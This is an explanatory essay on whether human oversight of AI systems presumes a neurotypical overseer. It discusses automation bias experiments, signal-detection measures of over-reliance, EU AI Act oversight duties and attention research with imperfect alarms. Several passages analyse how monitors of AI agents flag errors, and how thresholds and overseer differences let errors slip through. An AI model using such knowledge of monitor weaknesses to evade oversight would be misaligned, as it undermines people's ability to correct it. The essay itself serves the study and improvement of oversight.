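# Does human oversight of AI assume a neurotypical overseer?

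## What an overseer of AI has to do, and how people differ

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person watches an AI system at work and corrects, overrides or stops it when it errs. Oversight is meant to catch the errors that engineers could not remove in advance, in fields from medical diagnosis to hiring, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes it compulsory for high-risk systems. How well it works depends on the overseer. People differ in how long they can pay attention to a screen where little happens, in how they reason, in how much they enjoy effortful thinking (psychologists call this need for cognition) and in how readily they contradict a confident source. However, the rules, interfaces and experiments mostly deal with an average person. There is little direct evidence on whether human oversight assumes a neurotypical overseer, meaning someone whose mind works in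 roughly the common way, or on whether people with other kinds of mind rely on AI too much or too little, so both questions remain open.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop, using a case like that of a radiologist who checks head scans for bleeding with the help of an AI tool. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist monitors the tool's output and spots a missed bleed, judges that the miss endangers the patient, decides to override the tool, and rewrites the report, then starts again with the next scan. A slower version of the loop runs elsewhere in the hospital, where a clinical safety officer looks for patterns in the tool's errors and a clinical lead can suspend its use.

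Gaube and colleagues use the term oversight only for work done by people whom an organisation has assigned to the role and trained for it. Someone at home who checks a chatbot's answer about a medicine before acting on it goes through much the same steps, but with no training and nobody to refer a problem to. In the broad sense, an overseer is anyone who has to monitor an AI system and step in when it errs, at work or at home.

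### What each task asks of a mind

Watching takes sustained attention, and Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring. To notice an error, the overseer needs a cue on the screen and has to pick it out from everything else there. That takes attentional control (the ability to direct, hold and switch attention deliberately) and enough working memory to keep the scan in mind while reading the tool's output. Judging takes reasoning, knowledge of the field, and the motivation to think a case through when the tool has already given an answer. Intervening takes authority, which the employer supplies, and a willingness to act, which depends on the overseer's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility. It probably also draws on social perception when it means contradicting a colleague. This pairing of tasks and abilities is rough, and working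 memory and social perception are additions to Gaube and colleagues' list.

A person can do well at one task and fail at the next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents text reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. In half of the evaluations, the estimate was deliberately wrong. The residents placed each finding on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging, and then recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a return to yearly screening. When residents categorised a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still chose the AI's mistaken next step 19.4% of the time, an error that scoring only the category would have missed.

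The mix of tasks also shifts as AI works for longer stretches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Newer users let the agent run without approving its individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Some of the difference may reflect which users stay long enough to reach 750 sessions. If Anthropic's reading is right, experienced users have replaced many small judgements with watching and well-timed interruption, which presumably requires more sustained attention. The data include nothing about users' minds,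 so they can't show whether some people handle that change badly.

### The conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines effectiveness by four conditions, all of which an overseer has to meet. Causal power means being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button does not provide. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. Self-control means being able to choose any available course of action and follow through on it, which includes keeping one's attention on the job. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

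Differences between minds affect oversight most directly through self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that "a normal person cannot help but let their mind wander off". They argue that oversight then fails, whatever controls the person has. The standard in this example is a normal person, but someone whose attention drifts sooner than most people's could fail at a job that meets it, and someone who stays absorbed in repetitive material could do well at a job that doesn't. Their other examples of lost self-control are severe lack of sleep, intoxication and seizures, which are all temporary states rather than lasting traits.

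Epistemic access also varies from person to person. An overseer who reads quickly takes in a warning in small print on a crowded dashboard, but one with dyslexia may not, even though the designer disclosed it to both.

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If so, an overseer whose job was so monotonous that their attention was bound to lapse is not fully responsible for missing an error, and much of the responsibility moves to whoever designed the job.

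Sterz and colleagues discuss training, expertise, conscientiousness, exhaustion, motivation and automation bias as individual factors that help or hinder oversight, and mention vigilance and cognitive abilities in passing. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that experts who met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2025 went a little further by listing personalisation for overseers among their design requirements. The experts left open how far tools should adapt to individuals rather than stay general.

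### Trust, reliance and two ways of being wrong

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes trust as a psychological state, a willingness to delegate to a system and accept the vulnerability that comes with it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together. In the breast-imaging experiment, advanced residents reported almost no confidence in the wrong AI estimates and mostly ignored them, while early-stage residents had moderate confidence in them and followed them far more often.

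People also don't always rely most on what they trust most. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help for fear of looking incompetent. The same students distrusted AI but relied on it heavily. One, who knew that AI makes mistakes but could consult it in private, admitted: "I use it way more than I probably should." Eight students are too few to show how common this is, but they are enough to show that a questionnaire about trust can wrongly predict behaviour. If people rely on AI because asking a human is socially difficult, those who find asking especially difficult might rely on AI more than others who trust it equally, though Pal and colleagues did not test that.

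An overseer can rely on an AI too much or too little. The over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right outputs that the person rejects. Calibrated reliance keeps both rates low. Neither rate means much alone, because someone who accepts every output has an under-reliance rate of zero but an over-reliance rate of 100%.

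Psychologists have a standard way to combine the two. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies signal detection theory to the checking of AI-assisted work. Call the share of errors that a person corrects the hit rate, $H$, and the share of true statements that the person wrongly changes the false-alarm rate, $FA$. The over-reliance rate is then $1 - H$ and the under-reliance rate is $FA$. Two further quantities follow:

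$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, is how well the person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, $c$, is how much evidence of an error the person wants before stepping in.

Suppose Ana and Ben each review 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Ana catches 16 of the errors and wrongly rejects 8 good outputs. Ben catches 10 and wrongly rejects 2. Both are right 88 times out of 100, but Ana's over-reliance rate (the share of wrong outputs she accepts) is 20% and Ben's is 50%. Ben can tell good outputs from bad about as well as Ana can (his sensitivity is 2.0 and hers is 2.1), but he needs much stronger evidence before he rejects an output (his criterion is 1.0 and hers is 0.2). Clearer explanations would therefore probably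 do little for him. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues against judging AI tools by accuracy alone, since equal accuracy can hide different patterns of error.

Ben is not necessarily worse at the job. The best threshold for stepping in depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one output in five is wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, an overseer should step in only when the evidence is at least four times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. If missing an error is four times as harmful as stepping in on a good output, the overseer should step in whenever the evidence is more likely to come from a wrong output than a right one. Ana's habits therefore suit the head scans, while Ben's suit work where missing an error does little harm.

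Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its lack of output, despite contrary evidence. It produces errors of commission, when a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when a person misses something because the system raised no alarm. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reliable system makes this bias more likely, because it is rational to attend to other things when the machine is nearly always right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced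 readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

All of these measures require a correct answer to compare the person's decision against. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers have applied the idea of calibrated trust to decisions that have no such answer. A later scan or biopsy can show whether the radiologist was right to overrule the tool, but no comparable test can show whether a person was right to take a chatbot's advice about leaving a job. Over-reliance is much harder to define in such cases, and even harder to count.

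### Profiles, diagnoses and traits

A cognitive profile is a person's pattern of attention, memory, reasoning style, motivation to think and social perception. A neurodivergent person's profile differs markedly from most people's. Forms of neurodivergence include autism (differences in social communication and in handling sensory input, often with intense interests), ADHD (lasting difficulty regulating attention or impulses) and dyslexia (difficulty reading words fluently).

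Some researchers study these differences by recruiting people with a diagnosis, which is a clinician's yes-or-no judgement against set criteria. Others give a questionnaire, for example about ADHD symptoms, to anyone willing and treat the score as a measure of a trait that varies across everyone. Questionnaires are cheap and make large samples easy to collect, but applying their results to diagnosed people is guesswork. If students with more ADHD symptoms miss more errors, that is a trend among students, most of whom do not have ADHD. It may not hold for diagnosed adults, who may take medication or have spent decades working out ways to cope. Recruiting by diagnosis misses people who never got to see a clinician, and some people in any "neurotypical" comparison group would qualify for a diagnosis.

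Many autistic people also have ADHD or anxiety, so when an autistic group relies on AI differently from a comparison group, autism may not be the reason. Researchers have to measure the other conditions to find out.

An overseer with an unusual profile is not necessarily a worse one. *Neurodiversity-Aware Multimodal Affective Computing for Neurodevelopmental Assessment* (2026) uses the term "normative bias" for the mistake of treating distance from the population norm as sufficient evidence of poor functioning. The paper is about software for assessing developmental conditions, but the same mistake is easy to make about overseers.

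A group can also differ from others in its average or in its response to a design. Suppose a new warning raises everyone's catch rate by ten points, but one group starts and finishes five points behind the rest. That group has a lower average, but the warning helps it as much as anyone else. Now suppose the groups start level, and the warning helps most people but distracts one group so much that its catch rate falls. Group membership is then a moderator, which is a characteristic that changes the size or direction of an effect. This second case is more worrying because the warning raises the overall catch rate while lowering it for some of the people who use it.

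Medical experience is a moderator of this kind. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test of nine readers who looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced and very experienced readers both rated 63.3% unremarkable when they worked without the AI. When they could see the AI's false marks, the figure fell to 23.3% for inexperienced readers and did not change for very experienced ones. The group was small, but Dratsch and colleagues found the same pattern in mammography. Because these experiments sort readers by experience, they cannot show whether a cognitive profile can moderate the effect of an AI tool as strongly as experience does.

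### What averages and labels hide

Suppose 100 overseers test a new interface, and each faces 20 planted errors. Ninety catch 16 and ten catch 6. Together they catch $90 \times 16 + 10 \times 6 = 1{,}500$ of 2,000 errors, or 75%. A company that requires 70% approves the interface, even though ten of the overseers catch only 30%. A trial of a thousand overseers in the same mix would also give 75%. To detect the problem, the company would have to look at the spread of individual scores or count how many people fall below the threshold.

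In the breast-imaging experiment, the share of correct next steps across all residents was 84.0% when the AI's estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong. Among early-stage residents it fell from 77.3% to 45.3%, while among advanced residents it barely changed (90.7% to 89.3%). The overall drop of about 17 points is a real example of an average that describes neither group. With ten residents in each group, the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues could separate the groups only because they had recorded each resident's training. If the relevant difference had been one that nobody recorded, they could have reported only the pooled figure.

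Recruitment criteria can exclude a group from a study's average. Ventura and colleagues, who showed AI assessments of skin lesions to 418 people in the UK, admitted only people without colour vision deficiencies. That is sensible for a task built on colour images, but it leaves out people who may well use a skin-checking app. In the invented trial, dropping the ten low scorers would raise the result from 75% to 80% without any change to the interface. Designers may not have such users in mind either. In *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), an interview study of people who build human-like AI, 12 interviewees had not considered the accessibility needs of neurodivergent users. One interviewee left humour out of a system because these users might misread it.

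The opposite error is to infer too much from a label. If two groups' average scores for catching errors differ by half a standard deviation, and the scores in each group follow a normal curve of the same width, the curves still overlap by about 80% ($2\Phi(-0.25) \approx 0.80$). A random member of the lower-scoring group would do better than a random member of the other group about 36% of the time. If the groups are of equal size, membership accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in scores. An employer who rejected applicants because of the label would turn away many good overseers and hire many poor ones.

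The same gap looks bigger among the lowest scorers. If a job's minimum score is two standard deviations below the higher-scoring group's average, about 2.3% of that group falls short, compared with 6.7% of the other group, nearly three times the share. That is reason enough to include the lower-scoring group when testing an interface. An employer making a decision about one person would learn far more from planting a few dozen errors in that person's queue and counting how many they catch than from the diagnosis.

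## The overseer described in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, will soon give employers in the EU legal duties about whom they choose to oversee a high-risk AI system and how they equip that person. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it at work. For the head scans, the provider is the company that makes the AI tool and the deployer is the hospital. Almost all the rules on oversight are duties of the provider or the deployer, so readers have to infer what the legislators expected of the overseer.

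*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the oversight duties and weakened the AI literacy duty, but left the wording of the other provisions below unchanged.

| Provision | Who has to comply | Change in July 2026 | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers | Weaker duty | 2 February 2025 (new wording: 27 July 2026) |
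| Article 5(1)(b), exploiting vulnerabilities | Providers and deployers | None | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 14, human oversight | Providers | Later date | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 16(l), accessibility | Providers | Later date | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26(2), choice of overseer | Deployers | Later date | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The 2027 date applies to systems that the Act lists by use, such as software for hiring or scoring exams. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that already need outside safety approval, including many medical devices, so it probably covers the radiologist's tool. A system already on the market by its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Some overseers could therefore work for years with tools that nobody had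 to design for oversight.

### What the overseer has to be able to do

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 14(4) lists five things the provider must enable the overseer to do.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act says the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it well enough to detect anomalies. A provider might try to meet this requirement with a manual and a dashboard. The article sets no limit on how long a person can be required to watch the dashboard, although some people's attention fades much sooner than others'.

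The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly, using the interpretation tools available. If a tool prints a probability of haemorrhage beside each scan, the radiologist has to understand that number as the provider meant it, but a format that is clear to one radiologist may confuse another.

Two of the duties concern power over the system. The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or decline to use the system, and must be able to stop it safely, for example with a stop button. This is roughly what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. Anyone who can reach a stop button has that power, but someone who finds it hard to contradict a confident source may not use it.

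The last of the five duties is to remain aware of automation bias. It is the only one that deals with the overseer's psychology, and the only one that refers to a particular way a person's judgement can fail.

When AI identifies a person remotely, for instance from camera footage, Article 14(5) forbids anyone to act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. (EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.) A second checker helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. If each accepts 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 9%, but if the same resemblances fool both of them, the figure could stay close to 30%. Pairing people with different cognitive profiles would make sense if different things fool them, as they might, but Article 14 requires only that both have the necessary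 competence, training and authority.

### Whom the deployer can choose

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If an employee with dyslexia keeps missing warnings in small print, the employer could satisfy Article 26 either by providing software that reads the warnings aloud, which would seem to count as support, or by giving the job to someone else.

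McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, complains that "Nobody says who exactly the person is." According to McClune, the overseer is often someone the company already employed, and senior staff who lost their jobs are returning as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figure for how many overseers are contractors. It also overstates the lack of enforcement, since breaches of Article 14 can lead to large fines.

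The Omnibus's biggest change was to AI literacy. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but don't have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The legislators justified the change by saying that the old duty burdened companies, particularly small ones. The change matters most for people whom standard training doesn't reach. A company that shows everyone the same hour-long video can point to the video as its measure, even if an employee with ADHD took in very little of it.

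Article 4 requires companies to take account of differences in their staff's technical knowledge, experience, education and training. People acquire all of these, and the list leaves out attention, memory, reading and disability.

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so nobody has to train or support someone who checks a chatbot's answer at home.

### Automation bias as a legal duty

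Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 is, as far as they could tell, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found nothing in the Act's legislative history to explain why it names automation bias and no other.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on providers, when it should fall on deployers instead or as well. The bias arises in the deployer's workplace, and psychologists have traced it to tiredness, workload, training, accountability and traits such as conscientiousness, as well as to the interface. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the rest, including who does the job. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers plausibly share the duty, because the competence that Article 26 requires should include awareness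 of a bias that Article 14 treats as important, though this isn't explicit in the text.

The same division makes it hard to allow for differences between minds, because the deployer knows the overseer but usually can't change the software, and the provider, who can, doesn't know who will use it.

Laux and Ruschemeier also expect some providers to read the duty as requiring them only to tell overseers that automation bias exists. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider should have to find out whether its measures work. They add that warnings can make overseers so suspicious that they reject good outputs, which harms the deployer and the people affected by the decisions.

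The same warning can also affect people very differently. Suppose it makes Ana and Ben, the overseers from the earlier example, equally more suspicious, so that each one's criterion falls by 0.5 while their sensitivity stays the same. Out of 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, Ben would now catch about 14 errors instead of 10 and wrongly reject about 6 good outputs instead of 2. He would still judge 88 outputs correctly. Ana would catch about 18 errors instead of 16 but wrongly reject about 17 good outputs instead of 8, so she would judge only 81 correctly. If a missed error does four times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the warning would substantially reduce the harm from Ben's mistakes but not from Ana's.

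The duty would be difficult to enforce because awareness is a state of mind, and no one can prove from a single bad decision that automation bias caused it. Re-running the work as an experiment would usually cost too much, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight. An expert might check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. That seems risky where overseers differ, because a two-second approval could come from someone who wasn't looking or from someone who reads very fast.

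In many cases there is also no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% fairness threshold, but the deployer may still judge the selection fair. If the overseer accepts the selection, it is unclear whether they showed automation bias or made a defensible judgement.

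### The data protection supervisor's guidance

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data and use AI, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) to correct overly optimistic assumptions about oversight. The document offers practical guidance but no legal interpretation.

One of these assumptions is that a person with the final say really decides. Police officers in Durham, England, had the final say on whether a suspect went into custody or a rehabilitation programme, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed an algorithm's estimate of the risk of reoffending. Another is that operators are free to override the system. They may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system is right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. The EDPS therefore advises deployers to treat a system as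 though it were acting alone wherever people rely heavily on its recommendations. It also wants systems to display confidence levels and reasons, and to have interfaces that stimulate critical thinking.

This overseer is much more realistic than someone who needs only a manual and a stop button. But fear and deference affect people in general, and the EDPS's examples don't show how much they vary from person to person. If they vary widely, an interface that gives most operators the confidence to object could still leave the most deferential ones agreeing with everything.

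### Accessibility and vulnerability

The Act deals with disability most directly in Article 16(l), which requires providers to make high-risk systems comply with two EU directives on accessibility. Recital 80, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the aim as full and equal access for everyone affected by AI or using it, including people with disabilities, so the legislators had disabled users in mind. *EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that companies preparing for the Act have given the accessibility duty far less attention than risk classification or oversight.

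The scope of the duty is unclear. One of the directives covers the websites and apps of public bodies. The other, *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), known as the European Accessibility Act, mainly covers products and services for consumers. A radiologist's workstation fits neither description, but a disabled radiologist could argue that Article 16(l) extends the directives' requirements to every high-risk system. A provider could reply that the article only restates requirements that already apply.

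Accessibility is also a different goal from good oversight. The European Accessibility Act requires some products to offer a simpler mode for people with limited cognition. A simpler mode makes a system easier to operate, but it could make errors harder to catch if the designer simplifies the screen by removing signs of uncertainty. The two goals sometimes coincide. Before the AI Act was final, the European Disability Forum's *Ensure horizontal and mainstreamed accessibility requirements for all Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems* gave the example of a self-driving car whose oversight controls a disabled passenger can't use, which leaves the passenger unable to intervene.

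The Omnibus moved AI in machines out of the Act's main rules and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028. The list of provisions to carry over includes Article 14 but omits Articles 16 and 26. Machinery law already requires designers to adapt controls to operators' foreseeable characteristics and to avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration. These duties come closer than anything in Article 14 to recognising that operators have different minds.

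Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this seriously distorts the person's behaviour and causes significant harm or is likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. It covers AI of every risk level, so it could protect a chatbot user at home, and it applies even if nobody intended the distortion. It would rarely help an overseer. If a person with ADHD misses errors because a dashboard is badly designed, it would be a stretch to call that exploitation.

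### What employment law adds

Article 26 leaves a deployer's other legal duties in place, including, for employers, the duty to provide reasonable accommodation. Under the EU's Employment Equality Directive of 2000, an employer must take appropriate measures so that a disabled person can get a job, do it and advance in it, unless the burden would be disproportionate. For an overseer with ADHD, this might mean shorter periods of monitoring, alternating with other work. The employer doesn't have to keep someone who can't perform the essential functions of the job even with these measures.

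This duty concerns the individual overseer, which makes it the best answer to the charge that EU law ignores differences between overseers, but it has gaps. Employers usually act only after an employee has disclosed a disability, and many people don't disclose one or have never had a diagnosis. People whose attention is only a little worse than average don't qualify. The contractors McClune describes may have a weaker claim than employees. An employer can change shifts and training fairly easily, but has to ask the provider for a different alarm or layout.

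Accommodation can also conflict with measures against automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier mention testing candidates for susceptibility to bias, a common strategy against biases in general. If such a test screened out many disabled applicants, the employer might have to show that it fairly measures ability to do the job, and might have to let some applicants take it with the accommodations they would have at work. Otherwise, a test meant to improve oversight could exclude good checkers, including the kind of neurodivergent people some employers recruit specifically for checking.

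### Who has to test with different overseers

The Act doesn't require anyone to test oversight with a varied group of overseers. Providers have to document how accurate a system is for particular groups of people on whom deployers will use it, but not how well different groups of overseers catch its errors.

A requirement could still come from technical standards. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for the Act, and a provider that follows the finished standards will be presumed to comply. The standards are late, which is one reason legislators gave for the Omnibus, so their requirements for oversight are not yet settled. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" would be to test every oversight scheme for automation bias, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies want to impose the cost. As a cheaper option, they propose that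 standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, or include a checklist verified by psychologists.

The European Commission's guidelines don't yet fill the gap. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that, under the draft, a company can't escape the high-risk rules by putting a person in the loop. The Commission also planned 2026 guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on deployers' duties, but it does not appear to have published them by early December.

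### Does the Act assume a standard overseer?

The argument that the Act assumes a neurotypical overseer rests mostly on what the legislators chose to list. They recognised that overseers differ in training and experience, and that people whom AI affects or exploits may have disabilities, but they did not mention that overseers may have disabilities too. On this view, the overseer in Article 14 is a trained, attentive person who needs information, a warning about automation bias and a stop button.

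The opposing case starts from the Act's flexible wording. Article 14(3) ties oversight measures to the risks, the system's autonomy and the "context of use", and the five abilities in Article 14(4) apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The context of use could include who the user is. Article 14(4) also refers to the people assigned to oversight, not to a typical user, so a system that its assigned overseer can't interpret arguably fails the requirement even if other people can interpret it. The accessibility duty and employment law also support this reading.

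The flexible wording probably allows providers and deployers to adapt oversight to the person, but it is much less clear that it obliges them to find out when they need to. A hospital could buy an accessible tool, train its radiologists, grant every accommodation they request and still never learn that one of them accepts half of the tool's errors. If courts adopt Laux and Ruschemeier's view that measures have to work in practice, the hospital or its supplier would have to check that they do. Even then, a check that reported only the department's average could miss that radiologist.

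## Attention, ADHD and the supervision of imperfect automation

Many overseers depend on an alarm to tell them when to look. No alarm is perfect, so its designer has to choose between more missed problems and more false alarms. An experiment with students in a simulated tank suggests that missed problems do more harm to people who find it hard to control their attention, and that false alarms do more harm to people who find it easy. The students rated their own attention in a questionnaire and were not selected for having ADHD. The closest evidence on overseers with ADHD comes from partly automated cars, and it is mixed.

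### Missed targets and false alarms

Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, gave 24 university students three jobs at once: finding and firing at hostile soldiers around a tank, looking for more targets through a ground robot, and answering a question from a synthetic voice every 33 seconds. A recognition system helped them find the soldiers by signalling the direction of each one with a vibration at the waist and a mark on the screen. Each student drove three 15-minute routes, and operating the robot took more work on some than on others.

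The system was right in 12 of 20 cases for every student, but it raised false alarms for half the students and missed targets for the other half.

| System | Targets signalled | Targets missed | False alarms | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Prone to misses | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

On average, students found about 66% of the hostile soldiers with the system prone to false alarms and 55% with the one prone to misses. A designer who saw only these averages would choose the first system, but the better system depended on how students scored on a 21-item questionnaire about how well they focus and switch their attention. Low scorers found more soldiers when the system was prone to false alarms, while high scorers found more when it was prone to misses. If attention made no difference, a reversal at least this strong would occur by chance about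 1.5% of the time. The same reversal appeared in the robot task. Chen and Terrence (2009) reported these findings in *Effects of imperfect automation and individual differences on concurrent performance*, published in *Ergonomics*.

Chen and Terrence explain the reversal with a distinction between two ways of depending on an alarm. People can act when it sounds, which researchers call compliance, and they can assume that all is well when it is silent. False alarms usually make people less willing to act, and misses usually make them less willing to trust the silence.

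A student with low attentional control probably struggles to do three jobs at once, and so looks for soldiers mainly when the system signals one. If the system signals every soldier, this works well, and the false alarms lead only to a few wasted looks. Such students did about as well with this system as students in an earlier experiment whose alerts were always right. If the system misses eight soldiers out of ten, the same habit works very badly, because nothing prompts the student to look for the ones it misses.

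Students with high attentional control can switch between tasks more easily and keep checking their surroundings unprompted. When the system rarely gives an alert but is always right, they act on its alerts and find many of the soldiers it misses. When eight of its 18 alerts are false, they start to ignore alerts, including the ten real ones. Obeying every alert should let them find more than 80% of the soldiers, but they fall short of that.

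Some of the evidence for this account is weak. The surroundings also contained civilians, whom the system never signalled, so the number a student reported is a rough measure of how much they looked around unprompted. High scorers reported more civilians when the system was prone to misses, as the account predicts. Chen and Terrence call this statistically significant, but their test statistic, $F(1,16) = 3.60$, gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They also thought low scorers relied on the system more as the robot work got harder, but had too few students to confirm it.

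With 24 students, two systems and two levels of attention, each combination had only about six people. Chen (2011), in *Individual Differences In Human-Robot Interaction In A Military Multitasking Environment*, reviewed three experiments in this setting and again concluded that attentional control affects how people use unreliable aids, but only one of the three had unreliable alerts. The system was also right only 60% of the time, and Chen and Terrence cite a review in which Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid.

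High and low scorers reported about the same trust in the system, another case in which stated trust did not predict reliance.

### Why one alarm threshold cannot suit both

Most AI systems are more accurate than the tank's, but the choice between misses and false alarms remains. Suppose a program monitors an AI agent and flags suspicious actions. The agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong. With a low threshold, the program flags 18 of the errors and 98 of the 980 good actions. With a high threshold, it flags 12 errors and about 10 good actions. The program distinguishes errors from good actions equally well at both thresholds (its sensitivity, $d'$, is about 2.6). Because errors are rare, about five in six flags are false at the low threshold, even though the program is quite accurate.

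The number of errors the overseer catches is

$$C = aF + s(E - aF)$$

where $E$ is the number of errors, $F$ is the number the program flags, $a$ is the share of flags the overseer acts on, and $s$ is the share of the remaining errors that the overseer finds unaided. This assumes that an overseer who acts on a flag always recognises a real error.

Clara checks every flag and nothing else, so $a = 1$ and $s = 0$. She catches 18 errors at the low threshold and 12 at the high one. Dev also checks on his own initiative and finds half of the errors he doesn't catch through flags, so $s = 0.5$. At the high threshold, he acts on every flag and catches $12 + 0.5 \times 8 = 16$ errors. At the low threshold, he gets so tired of false alarms that he acts on only a fifth of the flags, and catches $3.6 + 0.5 \times 16.4 \approx 12$.

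Lowering the threshold therefore helps Clara catch six more errors and makes Dev miss four more. The average number they catch rises from 14 to 15, so a pooled test would slightly favour the setting that is worse for Dev. A threshold in between might be tolerable for both, but it can't be the best for both. The numbers are invented, and the conflict depends on how Dev reacts to false alarms. If he acted on more than two-thirds of the flags, he too would do better with the low threshold.

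Research on average users has produced conflicting advice about this. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a study of pilots, recommends accepting more false alarms, because a ratio of four false alarms to each miss improved both accuracy and performance on other tasks. However, Chen and Terrence cite an experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in which false alarms harmed the alarm's own task more than misses did, and harmed the other task at least as much. Chen and Terrence suspected that differences between people might explain such conflicts. If one sample had more people like Clara and another had more people like Dev, two sound experiments would favour opposite thresholds.

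### Working memory and other abilities

Researchers first looked for an explanation in working memory, since an overseer has to remember what the machine is doing while attending to something else. In some experiments, people with more working memory cope better with unreliable automation, but in others there is no clear relationship. Working memory tests may partly measure the ability to control attention, in which case attention could be the better predictor.

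It isn't clear, though, whether people with poor attentional control need more automation or less. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) tested people who managed a convoy with the help of a route-planning agent while also looking for targets. As the agent took over more of the planning, people with high self-rated attentional control did better, but those with low scores did not. In experiments with decision aids, by contrast, the highest level of automation helped people with low attentional control most. The tasks may explain the conflict. An agent that takes over route planning frees up attention for other work, but people who find it hard to redirect their attention may gain little from that. They have much less need to redirect it when a decision aid supplies the answer.

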